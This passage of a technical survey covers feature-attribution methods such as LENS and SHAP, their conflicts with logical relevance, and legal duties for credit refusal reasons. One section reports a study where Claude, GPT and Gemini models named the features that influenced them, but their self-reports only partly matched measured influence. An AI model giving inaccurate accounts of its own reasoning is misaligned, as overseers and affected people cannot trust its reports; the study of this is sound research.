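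Their algorithm, LENS, draws a sample from the context and goes through the factors from most to least preferred. It skips a factor if a preferred alternative is already on its list. Otherwise, it estimates the factor's sufficiency from the sample and adds the factor if the estimate reaches the threshold τ. Finally, it calculates the list's cumulative necessity, which is the share of inputs with outcome y that meet at least one listed factor or an extension of one. Raising τ makes each listed factor more reliable but usually lowers the cumulative necessity, because fewer factors qualify.

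In the earlier example of the applicant at (1, 1), suppose the context is four equally likely copies in which each feature either keeps its value or becomes 0, and τ is 0.9. Under the AND rule, keeping x₁ or x₂ alone has a sufficiency of only ½, so LENS lists a single factor, keeping both. Under the OR rule, it lists keeping x₁ and keeping x₂ as separate factors and omits the pair. The cumulative necessity is 1 under both rules, but the lists show which rule the lender uses.

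Watson and colleagues prove that LENS finds all the minimal factors and no others if their exact sufficiency is known. When sufficiency is estimated from a sample, LENS finds as many of these factors as any method can at a given false positive rate. Other researchers use logical proof to compute minimal sets that are sufficient without exception.

### Anchors, counterfactuals and Shapley values as special cases

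With a suitable context, the framework reproduces several familiar explanations. The precision of an anchor (the share of covered cases given the same decision) is the sufficiency of the anchor's rule. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that is sufficient for the opposite outcome. Pearl's two measures are also both kinds of sufficiency, since what Pearl calls the necessity of a cause is the sufficiency of its absence for the absence of the outcome.

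For Shapley values, the factor is that the features in a set S keep their values while the model receives random values for the rest. If the model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the value function v(S) is the sufficiency of S for approval, meaning the probability of approval when the features in S are fixed in this way. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in sufficiency when that feature is added to a set of other features. LENS reports the sets themselves, so the reader does not have to guess which combination of features produced an average.

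Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 German Credit cases and 25 emails that a model had classified as spam or legitimate. LENS found a set with higher sufficiency than the same number of SHAP's top features at every size from one to nine. This is expected, because LENS, unlike SHAP, chooses the set with the highest sufficiency. But the result shows that picking the best individual features can miss the best combination.

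LENS and the Anchors algorithm were compared on 100 German Credit cases, with a target sufficiency of 0.9. Anchors fell short of the target in 14% of cases and LENS in none. For 50 people from the Adult-Income data, LENS usually found smaller changes that reversed the prediction than DiCE did.

LENS requires a lot of computing time because it has to examine every set of features, about a million sets for twenty features. Watson and colleagues kept the spam experiment manageable by dividing each email into a few parts, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence. They consider having few parts an advantage, since people struggle to use explanations with many components.

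### Sets that are both necessary and sufficient

Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, look for one small set of features that meets both demands. They use two gaps:

- The sufficiency gap is the distance between the prediction and the model's average output when only the features in the set are known.
- The necessity gap is the distance between the average output when only the other features are known and the average output when no features are known.

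They then choose the set, up to a maximum size, that minimises

w · (sufficiency gap) + (1 − w) · (necessity gap)

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. If the minimum is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/w and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − w).

This kind of necessity is stricter than the ones above. For the model x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, removing x₁ lowers the output from 2 to 1. Since the output does not fall to 0, x₁ alone has a necessity gap of 1.

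Asking for both properties at once also hides the difference between the AND and OR rules. The pair of features has gaps of 0 under both rules, so it is the best set in either case. A single feature has gaps of 1 and 0 under the AND rule and 0 and 1 under the OR rule. With w = ½, its combined gap is ½ under both, so the combined gap, like the SHAP scores, does not distinguish the two rules. Bharti and colleagues prove that a small combined gap guarantees the chosen set a high Shapley value in a game with two players, the chosen set and all the remaining features together. The guarantee requires w = ½.

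Their main experiments used two image classifiers. One detects bleeding in brain scans, and they explained its output on 20 scans in which it had found bleeding. Integrated Gradients and several other standard methods could identify small sufficient sets of pixels, but only the methods that directly minimised the necessity gap identified necessary sets. The sufficient sets showed one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, because the classifier needs only one area to detect bleeding. The necessary sets included at least part of every area. A doctor who saw only a sufficient set might overlook some of the bleeding that the classifier had detected.

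The other classifier detects smiles. For 100 smiling faces, the sufficient set typically covered the mouth. When Bharti and colleagues kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth, the new face still smiled, because the eyes and dimples showed the expression. The necessary set also included the eyes and dimples. When the researchers generated new pixels for the whole necessary set, half the faces no longer smiled.

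This comparison has the same weakness as the one between LENS and SHAP, because the winning methods minimised the quantity that the test measured. Closing the necessity gap doesn't always reverse a decision. In one scan, hiding all the bleeding lowered the output only to about 0.64, which is the classifier's output for an average image. If the threshold for reporting bleeding is 0.5, the classifier would still report it in this scan.

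Two papers from 2026 also combine the two properties. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) scores parts of a time series by the probability that keeping them alone preserves the prediction and removing them changes it, though it also defines separate scores. Under either of the lending rules, a single feature would have a joint score of 0. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs that maximise

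P(output in B, given an input in A) × P(output outside B, given an input outside A)

If A is the region where x₁ = 1, B is approval and all four inputs are equally likely, the score is ½ × 1 under the AND rule and 1 × ½ under the OR rule. The product is ½ in both cases, so only the separate factors distinguish the rules.

### Which changes count as possible

A feature is necessary or sufficient only relative to the changes under consideration. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5, and the input is (1, 1). With a baseline of 0.5 for both features, replacing x₂ with its baseline leaves the sum at exactly 0.5, so x₂ is unnecessary and SHAP gives (1, 0). With a baseline of 0.49, the same replacement lowers the sum to 0.499, so both features are necessary and SHAP gives (½, ½).

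Context can make sufficiency and necessity look contradictory. Watson and colleagues explained a sentiment model's negative verdict on the words "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched". In a sentence of placeholder words, inserting "choose" was enough for a negative verdict. But replacing "even" with a placeholder in the full sentence made the verdict positive although "choose" was still there, so "choose" was sufficient among placeholders but not among the words that originally surrounded it.

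Pawar and colleagues (2024) used three medical datasets to measure how the choice of altered inputs affects the agreement between attributions and separate scores for necessity and sufficiency. On the heart disease data, the rank correlation between SHAP and sufficiency was 0.62 when SHAP used only inputs with the opposite prediction, and 0.21 when it used only inputs with the same prediction. For necessity, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.20. The direction of the result makes sense, because explaining why a patient was classified differently from others requires comparing the patient with those others. However, all the classifiers were linear, so the result may not hold for models with interactions.

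The same issue arises when language models explain their own decisions. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to recommend one of 13 financial advisors to a client described by 18 features, and to rate the risk of prompts containing three or four suspicious passages. Each model also named the three features that had influenced it most. The researchers then altered or isolated one feature at a time and recorded whether the decision changed.

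The models' rankings agreed only partly with these tests. For the advisors, the average rank correlation was 0.35 with both necessity and sufficiency, while for the prompts it was 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. In 58% of advisor cases, at least one feature that the model had not named was more necessary than the weakest feature it had named. Chance contributes to this figure because each score comes from only three trials, and the comparison is between the highest of fifteen scores and the lowest of three. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5.4, which left out a more sufficient feature in 76% of advisor cases without reasoning and in 40% at high effort.

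The results also depended on the type of replacement. When Pawar and colleagues replaced a suspicious passage with one from a contrasting risk category, the top-ranked feature had an average necessity of 0.71. When they used another passage of the same kind, its average necessity was 0.31, and the three named features were about equally necessary. The first replacement tests whether the category of risk matters, and the second tests whether the exact wording does.

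### Whether a causal model of the world is needed

In an expanded version of their paper, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022) discuss an imaginary sample of 100 loan applicants:

| Decision | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 10 |
| Refused | 45 | 40 |

Only a third of approved applicants have a degree, which suggests that a degree isn't necessary for approval. But four fifths of applicants without a degree were refused, which could suggest that it is. Watson and colleagues prefer the first measure, P(x | y), because a necessary condition should cover every route to the outcome. They say the second measures how sufficient the lack of a degree is for refusal.

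The preferred measure can also mislead, by making a common feature look necessary when the model ignores it. If 99% of applicants have a telephone and the model ignores telephones, about 99% of approved applicants will have one, so a telephone will look almost perfectly necessary. The second measure misleads in the table because refusals are common overall. Graduates were refused even more often, at 90%.

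Pearl's measure avoids both problems by counting how many of the five approved graduates would have been refused without their degrees. The table is compatible with any number from zero to five, even if its data come from an experiment that assigned degrees at random. Watson and colleagues regard such unobservable quantities as unnecessary. For a trained model, though, part of the difficulty disappears, because the lender can delete the degree from the five applications and run the model again.

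That calculation leaves everything else in the application unchanged, but a person without a degree might also have a different job and a lower income. One needs a causal model of the world to work out the consequences of a different life, but not to find how the predictive model responds to an altered application. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues address only the predictive model's response, since they assume that any feature can change without affecting the others. Galhotra and colleagues, who adapted Pearl's measures to machine learning in 2021, called non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading". Watson and colleagues reject this as inconsistent with how people commonly use the terms, and their context can include a causal model or leave it out.

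For a 23-year-old refused credit in the German Credit data, the advice depends on whether features are assumed to change independently. If they are, the options include a more highly skilled job, a shorter loan, or being 34 with a different savings status. Under an assumed causal model in which age affects other features, the easiest option is to be 24. This advice is less reliable than it looks because the threshold τ was 0, so a listed change may work only rarely. The simulation also adds random noise when it recalculates the features that depend on age, and some of the apparent benefit of being a year older could come from that noise.

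A method described in causal terms can still fail to identify what causes the model's output. Chen and colleagues describe their method as intervening on the inputs, which they treat as causes that do not affect one another. But they draw those inputs from the data, so their method, like conditional removal, can credit a feature that the model ignores. For example, suppose a model outputs x₁, which is 0 or 1, and x₂ is a copy of x₁ that the model does not use. The region where x₂ = 1 still gets a perfect score for necessity and sufficiency.

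## Conflicts between Shapley values and logical relevance

Researchers in formal explainability use logical proof to find the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction. In several papers from 2023 and 2024, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed that these sets can conflict with Shapley values. A feature in none of the sets can get a larger SHAP score than a feature in one of them. Huang and Marques-Silva concluded that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining predictions, but that conclusion depends on what the scores are supposed to measure.

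### Smallest guaranteeing sets

A set of features guarantees the prediction at an input if the model gives the same prediction to every input that has the same values for those features. It is a smallest guaranteeing set if dropping any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is logically relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one smallest guaranteeing set, and irrelevant otherwise.

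Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use this model as an example:

f = (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)

A lender could use it to judge existing customers (x₁ = 1) by their repayment record (x₂ = 1 if good) and everyone else by their income (x₃ = 1 if high).

An existing customer with a poor record and a high income, (1, 0, 1), is refused. Being an existing customer and having a poor record together guarantee the refusal, but neither does so alone. No other minimal set of features guarantees it, so income is irrelevant.

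We compute SHAP scores by treating all eight inputs as equally likely and counting approval as 1. Revealing the high income first raises the average output from ½ to ¾. If we already know only the poor record, revealing the income raises the average from ¼ to ½. If we already know that the applicant is an existing customer, income makes no difference. The score for income is therefore ⅓ · ¼ + ⅙ · ¼ = ⅛, although income is irrelevant.

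| Input | Smallest guaranteeing sets | SHAP scores of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), refused | {x₁, x₂} | −¼, −⅜, ⅛ |
| (1, 1, 1), approved | {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} | 0, ⅜, ⅛ |

The second row has the opposite conflict. Being an existing customer is relevant to the approval, but its score is 0. Revealing it after the good record raises the average by ¼, revealing it after the high income lowers the average by ¼, and in the other orders it changes nothing.

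Relevance can also be defined in terms of change, because a feature belongs to a smallest guaranteeing set exactly when it belongs to a smallest set of features that can reverse the prediction. For the refused customer, the smallest sets that can reverse the prediction are {x₁} and {x₂}. Getting a different prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature.

### How often they conflict

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features at all 16 inputs. For each conflict, the table gives the share of functions where it occurs for at least one input. Features are ranked by the absolute size of their scores. The last figure comes from *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024).

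| Conflict | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| The first and third conflicts occur at the same input | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% |

These are percentages of functions, and conflicts are less common among individual predictions. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input, but this happens in only 10% of the roughly one million combinations of function and input.

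Most of these functions don't resemble models anyone would train, so *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also examines two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 19.7% of the inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis and 16.8% of the inputs to a tree for judging whether fruit is ripe. For decision diagrams built from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

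The conflicts persist as the number of features grows. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, some Boolean function gives an irrelevant feature the largest score. But these proofs show that such functions exist, not that they are common. Of the roughly 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five features, the proofs guarantee that at least 14 give a relevant feature a score of zero.

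### Why they conflict

Once a set of features guarantees the prediction, revealing more features can't change the average output. A feature's Shapley value therefore comes entirely from sets that do not guarantee the prediction, where the average includes inputs with other predictions. In the lending example, income gets its score from the orders in which it is revealed before customer status, when the average still includes non-customers.

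The size of those other predictions matters too. Marques-Silva and Huang imagine two models that predict how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. Both predict 1 for every honours student and 0 for most others. They differ only on arts students without honours. The first model predicts 7 activities for those from urban homes and 4 for the rest, and the second predicts 3 and 2. For an urban honours student of science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction in both models, but the SHAP scores differ:

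| Model | Honours | Urban home | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.08 | −0.50 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

The calculation explains this change, although Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason for it inscrutable. In the first model, honours status has two effects on the average that cancel exactly. It lowers the average when the student's field is unknown, because some arts students without honours have so many activities. It raises the average once we know that she studies science, because science students without honours have none.

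These conflicts also occur when Shapley values are computed with a single baseline instead of averages. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ = 1, and 2·x₂ otherwise. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are (0, 1), although x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output.

### Repaired scores

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva keep Shapley's formula and blame the conflicts entirely on the value function. They propose two main replacements:

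- The similarity function gives the share of inputs matching on S that get the same prediction, which is a form of probabilistic sufficiency.
- The guarantee function is 1 if S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise.

With the guarantee function, revealing a feature adds 1 if the revealed features now guarantee the prediction and didn't before, and 0 otherwise. The features that can add 1 are the members of minimal guaranteeing sets, so a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. This score is a version of the Shapley–Shubik index from 1954, which measures how often a committee member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

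| Input | Similarity scores | Guarantee scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), refused | ¼, ⅜, −⅛ | ½, ½, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1), approved | 0, ⅜, ⅛ | ⅙, ⅔, ⅙ |

The similarity function removes the influence of the size of the other predictions. In both student models, it gives honours status ½ and the other features 0. But for a model with only two outcomes, it only changes the signs for one of them, so both conflicts in the lending example remain. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees with more than two outcomes, taken from earlier work on these conflicts. The standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one at 43 of 112 inputs, and the similarity version did so at none. That is encouraging, but the trees are too few and too small to show how the similarity version performs in general.

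The guarantee function is harder to compute. For d-DNNF circuits, a restricted kind of logical circuit that can represent binary decision trees, algorithms can compute both the usual SHAP scores and similarity scores in polynomial time. Computing guarantee scores for these circuits is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Any other score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features is also NP-hard to compute for these circuits, because it would reveal which features are relevant, and determining that is already NP-complete. Guarantee scores take only polynomial time if the model is given as a full table of inputs and outputs, but the table at least doubles in size with each added feature.

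For numerical outputs, logical relevance also depends on how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In their main example, Létoffé and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1, 1.5 at (0, 1) and −0.5 at (0, 0). They set the tolerance at 0.5 and call x₂ irrelevant at (1, 1). But by their definition, 1.5 then counts as similar to 1, so fixing x₂ at 1 is enough to guarantee a similar output, which makes x₂ relevant. A slightly smaller tolerance makes x₂ irrelevant, as they intended.

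In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé adopt the guarantee function, propose a practical way to estimate its scores, and report preliminary experiments. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the properties a repaired value function should have, including that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Others, including Biradar and colleagues (2024), compute scores directly from the smallest guaranteeing sets, using other measures of voting power. This can require listing all of these sets, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

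The repair has two drawbacks. Guarantee scores add up to 1, so they lack completeness. They are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction.

### Whether a conflict is a fault

One objection to Huang and Marques-Silva is that relevance to a guarantee and average contribution are different quantities, so a conflict between them does not show that either is wrong. They reject this objection, writing that it would "mystify" them if the scores in their examples had some meaning that would not mislead people. They also quote a 2010 paper that helped introduce Shapley values for explaining predictions, according to which any feature with "no influence on the prediction" is assigned a contribution of 0.

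Their examples refute that promise if "influence" means relevance to a guarantee. But the scores still have their usual meaning as shares of the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. The first student model predicts 1 activity for this student and about 1.42 on average, and the scores add up to the difference of −0.42.

Some of the conflicts also arise because relevance leaves out evidence against a prediction. In the meningitis tree, petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) always lead to a positive diagnosis. The tree also predicts the disease for one patient without petechiae, whose age and home area guarantee the prediction, as do age and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, but its score of −0.14 is larger in magnitude than the scores of 0.04 for area and vomiting.

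A doctor would probably want to know that the missing petechiae counted against the diagnosis, but relevance cannot show this. Petechiae can only make a positive diagnosis more likely in this tree, so any set of feature values that guarantees the diagnosis when petechiae are absent also guarantees it when they are present. Their absence is therefore never needed. The refused customer's high income is irrelevant for the same reason.

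Relevance is not a good measure of importance either, because a single exception can make a feature relevant. Suppose a model has twenty features and approves everyone with x₁ = 1 unless the other nineteen are all 0. For an applicant with a 1 for every feature, x₁ and any one other feature form a smallest guaranteeing set, so all twenty features are relevant. Yet when x₁ = 1, the other nineteen change the decision only if they are all 0, which is one combination in 524,288. Their SHAP scores, about 0.00000005 each, better reflect how rarely they matter. Guarantee scores also distinguish x₁, which scores 0.95, from the other features, which score about 0.003 each.

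### Choosing between them

The features with the highest SHAP scores may not guarantee a prediction, so someone who needs to know which features do has to compute a guaranteeing set. Finding one minimal set, where dropping any feature would lose the guarantee, is simpler than finding them all. The procedure starts with every feature and tries dropping each in turn, leaving it out if the rest still guarantee the prediction. This takes one check per feature, but each check is a proof about every possible input. Such proofs are easy for a single decision tree and can be very hard for a large neural network. Features left out of one minimal set may still be relevant, since they may belong to others.

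Ordinary Shapley values still suit someone who wants to know how a prediction came to differ from the average, but that person should check how accurate the estimates are. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the standard SHAP tool with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs to six small models, each with six to ten features. The tool ranked the features correctly for only 3.5% of the inputs.

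## What the results imply for legally required reasons

Earlier sections left users to decide which question an attribution should answer. When a lender refuses an application, the law partly determines that question. US law requires the lender to name the main factors behind the refusal, and EU law requires an explanation that helps the applicant contest the refusal. Neither prescribes an attribution method, and several of the impossibility theorems concern guarantees that neither law requires.

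### Reasons for a refusal under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to specific reasons. Section 1002.9 of the regulation requires the lender's adverse action notice to state the principal reasons. A notice is insufficient if it says only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards.

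The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile". No specific number of reasons is required, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

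Some of these rules determine which function an attribution must explain. If a lender scores applications and then has staff review them, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. An attribution of the score would miss an automatic refusal made outside the score, but an attribution of the final decision would not. With an output of 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, SHAP always gives such a fact the highest attribution or a tie for it, because adding the fact to any set of other features brings the value function to 1.

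If a lender uses a credit score in refusing credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, and the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the reasons for refusal required under Regulation B.

The CFPB also issued two circulars on adverse action notices, Circular 2022-03 on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and Circular 2023-03 on the proper use of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The US National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports that the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day because its policy is now not to issue guidance, and that its notice did not question their content. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, and the commentary on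 reasons has no exception for complex models.

### Explanations under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her suggested very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

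The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty by pointing to the complexity of its system. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. The court added that, for credit profiling like this, a national court could find it enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

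The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a significant decision is based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The current text of *Article 86*, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, lets the affected person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It therefore probably matters most when an employee makes the decision with the help of a score, since the GDPR right that the court interpreted concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

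Going by its wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but this covers only rules in the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended Act still lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

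However, the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk. Another provision exempts most high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect, unless their design later changes significantly. It is therefore unclear how much a borrower can demand under Article 86, either before December 2027 or from a lender that keeps an older system.

### One scorecard, two first reasons

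A scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender's scorecard has two factors, A with up to 40 points and B with up to 60, and the pass mark is 75. The lender refuses an applicant who gets 20 points for A and 30 for B.

| | Factor A | Factor B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Average of barely approved applicants | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Average of all applicants | 28 | 45 | 73 |
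| Shortfall from barely approved applicants | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Shortfall from all applicants | 8 | 15 | 23 |

The CFPB commentary describes two ways to select the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Either method meets the regulation's requirements. Factor A comes first in the comparison with barely approved applicants, and factor B in the comparison with all applicants.

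Both shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. A scorecard has no interactions between factors, so a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the baseline group's average. With barely approved applicants as the baseline, the values are 20 − 35 = −15 and 30 − 40 = −10. They add up to −25, which is the applicant's total of 50 minus the baseline's average total of 75. With all applicants as the baseline, the values are −8 and −15, which add up to 50 − 73 = −23.

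Every other complete and linear method would give the same values for the same baseline. The two first reasons therefore differ only because of the choice of baseline, not because of interactions, correlated features, sampling errors or a model too complex to read. Even a lender with the simplest possible model has to choose a baseline.

If the scorecard has more than two factors, the choice of comparison group can change which reasons the lender lists, not just their order. Suppose it also has factors C, D and E, with shortfalls of 14, 13 and 12 in both comparisons. A notice with four reasons would then name A, C, D and E if the lender compares the applicant with barely approved applicants, and B, C, D and E if it compares the applicant with all applicants. Since the lender may not omit a principal reason, "principal" must mean principal according to the lender's chosen method.

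### Which attribution methods fit the commentary

Neural networks and tree ensembles don't assign points to each factor, so a lender can't apply either comparison to them directly. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. On a scorecard, SHAP with the matching baseline gives identical results, and so do Integrated Gradients and occlusion. This is a good argument for using SHAP on more complex models, but it applies to the other two methods as well. The three methods give different results once a model has interactions, and the commentary gives no basis for choosing among them.

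It does count against some other methods. The gradient of a linear score is the same for every applicant, so a lender that used it would give everyone the same reasons. Conditional removal and averaging over several models can both credit a feature that the lender's model ignores, so a notice based on either could name a factor that the lender never scored, which the commentary forbids.

The lender must also decide what counts as one factor, and the commentary has no rule about this. A model might contain several columns about debt, and the earlier example with a duplicated feature showed that merging or splitting columns can change which factor ranks first.

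### Three legal demands

The table separates what the theorems and examples show to be unattainable from what these legal texts never promised.

| Demand | Unattainable | Never promised |
|---|---|---|
| Name the principal factors | One order that holds for every accepted comparison | An account of how each factor counted (US) |
| Tell people what change would have altered the result | A reliable answer from SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores alone, for an unrestricted model | Approval by a later model |
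| Give consistent reasons | For some models, useful directions that never jump between similar applicants; one faithful ranking for models that rank features differently | The same reasons for similar applicants or after retraining |

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what people can infer from SHAP scores about the effect of changing a feature. A US notice that only lists factors doesn't describe such effects, so it can be accurate despite the theorem. But an applicant who reads "income" on the notice will probably assume that a higher income would have helped, and the lender has no duty to check whether this is true.

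The results of Günther and colleagues also apply to these notices. SHAP scores are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and a list of the highest-scoring factors can be written from the scores alone, so the list can't be informative either. But the commentary doesn't entitle applicants to any information about how the model treats other people.

EU law sets a higher standard because the explanation has to help people contest the decision. Günther and colleagues see a problem for legal settings, where people expect explanations to be reliable and not misleading. They cite Bordt and colleagues (2022), who found that post-hoc explanations do not serve their purpose in many legal contexts, and Freiesleben and colleagues (2026), who showed that such explanations are not enough to contest an algorithmic decision.

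How far this conclusion follows from the theorems depends on why the person objects. Someone who suspects an error in their data needs to know which data the system used and what they contained. The GDPR gives access to both, and the theorems do not affect this. Someone who suspects the lender treated similar people better needs to know how the model behaves on other applicants, and SHAP scores do not guarantee that information for a complex model. Someone who thinks a factor should not count at all is disputing policy, which no attribution could settle.

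### The change that would have altered the result

The scorecard shows why a principal factor may not be the one that could have reversed the decision. Raising the applicant's points for A to the maximum of 40 gives a total of 70, which is still too low for approval. Raising the points for B from 30 to 55 gives 75, which is enough. Only a change in B could have reversed the decision by itself, although A ranks first when the applicant is compared with barely approved applicants.

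The lender can find out how different values would change the score by recalculating it with those values. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not prevent this, so the lender can give the kind of explanation the CJEU described for any model it can run.

There is more than one such explanation. The applicant could also have passed with 15 more points for A and 10 more for B, or with 20 more for A and 5 more for B. The judgment gives no rule for choosing among these changes, and which is easiest for the applicant depends on facts that the lender may not know. Fokkema and colleagues proved that, for some models, any method that always points towards an achievable approval must change its advice abruptly somewhere. The judgment contains no duty to give similar people similar advice, though such a change would breach one.

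The court also referred to explanations of what would have led to a different result. Such an explanation concerns a decision the company has already made, so it remains true after the lender retrains its model. It does not entitle the person to a loan if they make the change it describes and apply again.

### Consistent reasons

US lenders must name factors they actually scored, and companies in the EU must explain the procedure they actually applied. Both requirements concern the model that made the decision. In the terms of Caraker and colleagues' theorem, the law requires a faithful explanation but not one that stays the same across all equally good models. A notice with a few reasons also doesn't need a full ranking of features.

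The theorems do not justify inconsistency that a lender can avoid. For example, sampling error can cause two runs of the same method on the same model and application to give different reasons. The duty of accuracy then gives the lender a reason to use larger samples or an exact calculation.

### Whether a notice can turn on a random seed

Caraker and colleagues claim that US credit notices can depend on chance. They describe a lending model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85. They write that SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 models that differ only in their random seed, and the debt ratio first in the rest. They conclude that the lender's notice changes "based solely on the training randomness".

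Their theorem does not establish this, because it concerns each feature's overall importance in a model, whereas a notice concerns one applicant. Income may be the most important feature overall without being a reason for refusing someone whose income is high.

An individual's reasons can still depend on which model the lender uses. Suppose that the models 2·x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2·x₂ predict repayment equally well, and that both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If reasons are measured against the average applicant, about 63% of people who are below average on both features have a different first reason under each model. But both features lower these people's scores in both models, so a notice with room for four reasons may well name both under either model. People who are below average on only one feature have that feature as their only adverse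 factor in both models.

Whether retraining produces such different models depends on the data. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in their own test on loan data, so a high correlation alone is not enough to predict that income and the debt ratio would each rank higher about half the time.

When a seed changes the model this much, it can also change the decision. An applicant with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −0.2 scores −2.2 in the first model and −1.4 in the second. A lender that refuses everyone below −2 would refuse this applicant with the first seed and approve them with the second. The applicant then has a stronger complaint about the arbitrary decision than about the notice, because the notice can correctly describe the model the lender used.

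Caraker and colleagues also argue that unreliable SHAP audits for discrimination are a "known and foreseeable circumstance" under Article 13 of the AI Act. That article covers what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the organisation that uses it, such as a lender, so it gives borrowers no right to the information. It also doesn't apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

### What regulators could require

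A regulator could prescribe one method and one baseline, which would make notices from different lenders comparable and easier to check. The theorems don't identify a correct baseline, but barely approved applicants are a better choice given the purpose of a refusal notice. Suppose someone gets 29 points for A and 45 for B on the scorecard above. The total of 74 is one point too low, but neither score is below the average for all applicants, so a comparison with that average gives no reason for the refusal. A comparison with barely approved applicants gives a shortfall of 6 points on factor A. Refused applicants always have at least one shortfall against this group, because their total is below the pass mark, the group's average total is at least the pass mark, and the differences on the individual factors add up to the difference in totals.

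For models with interactions, the regulator would also have to choose between SHAP and its rivals and decide how to group columns into factors. A single prescribed method could be easier to game. Günther and colleagues cite research in which developers build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless.

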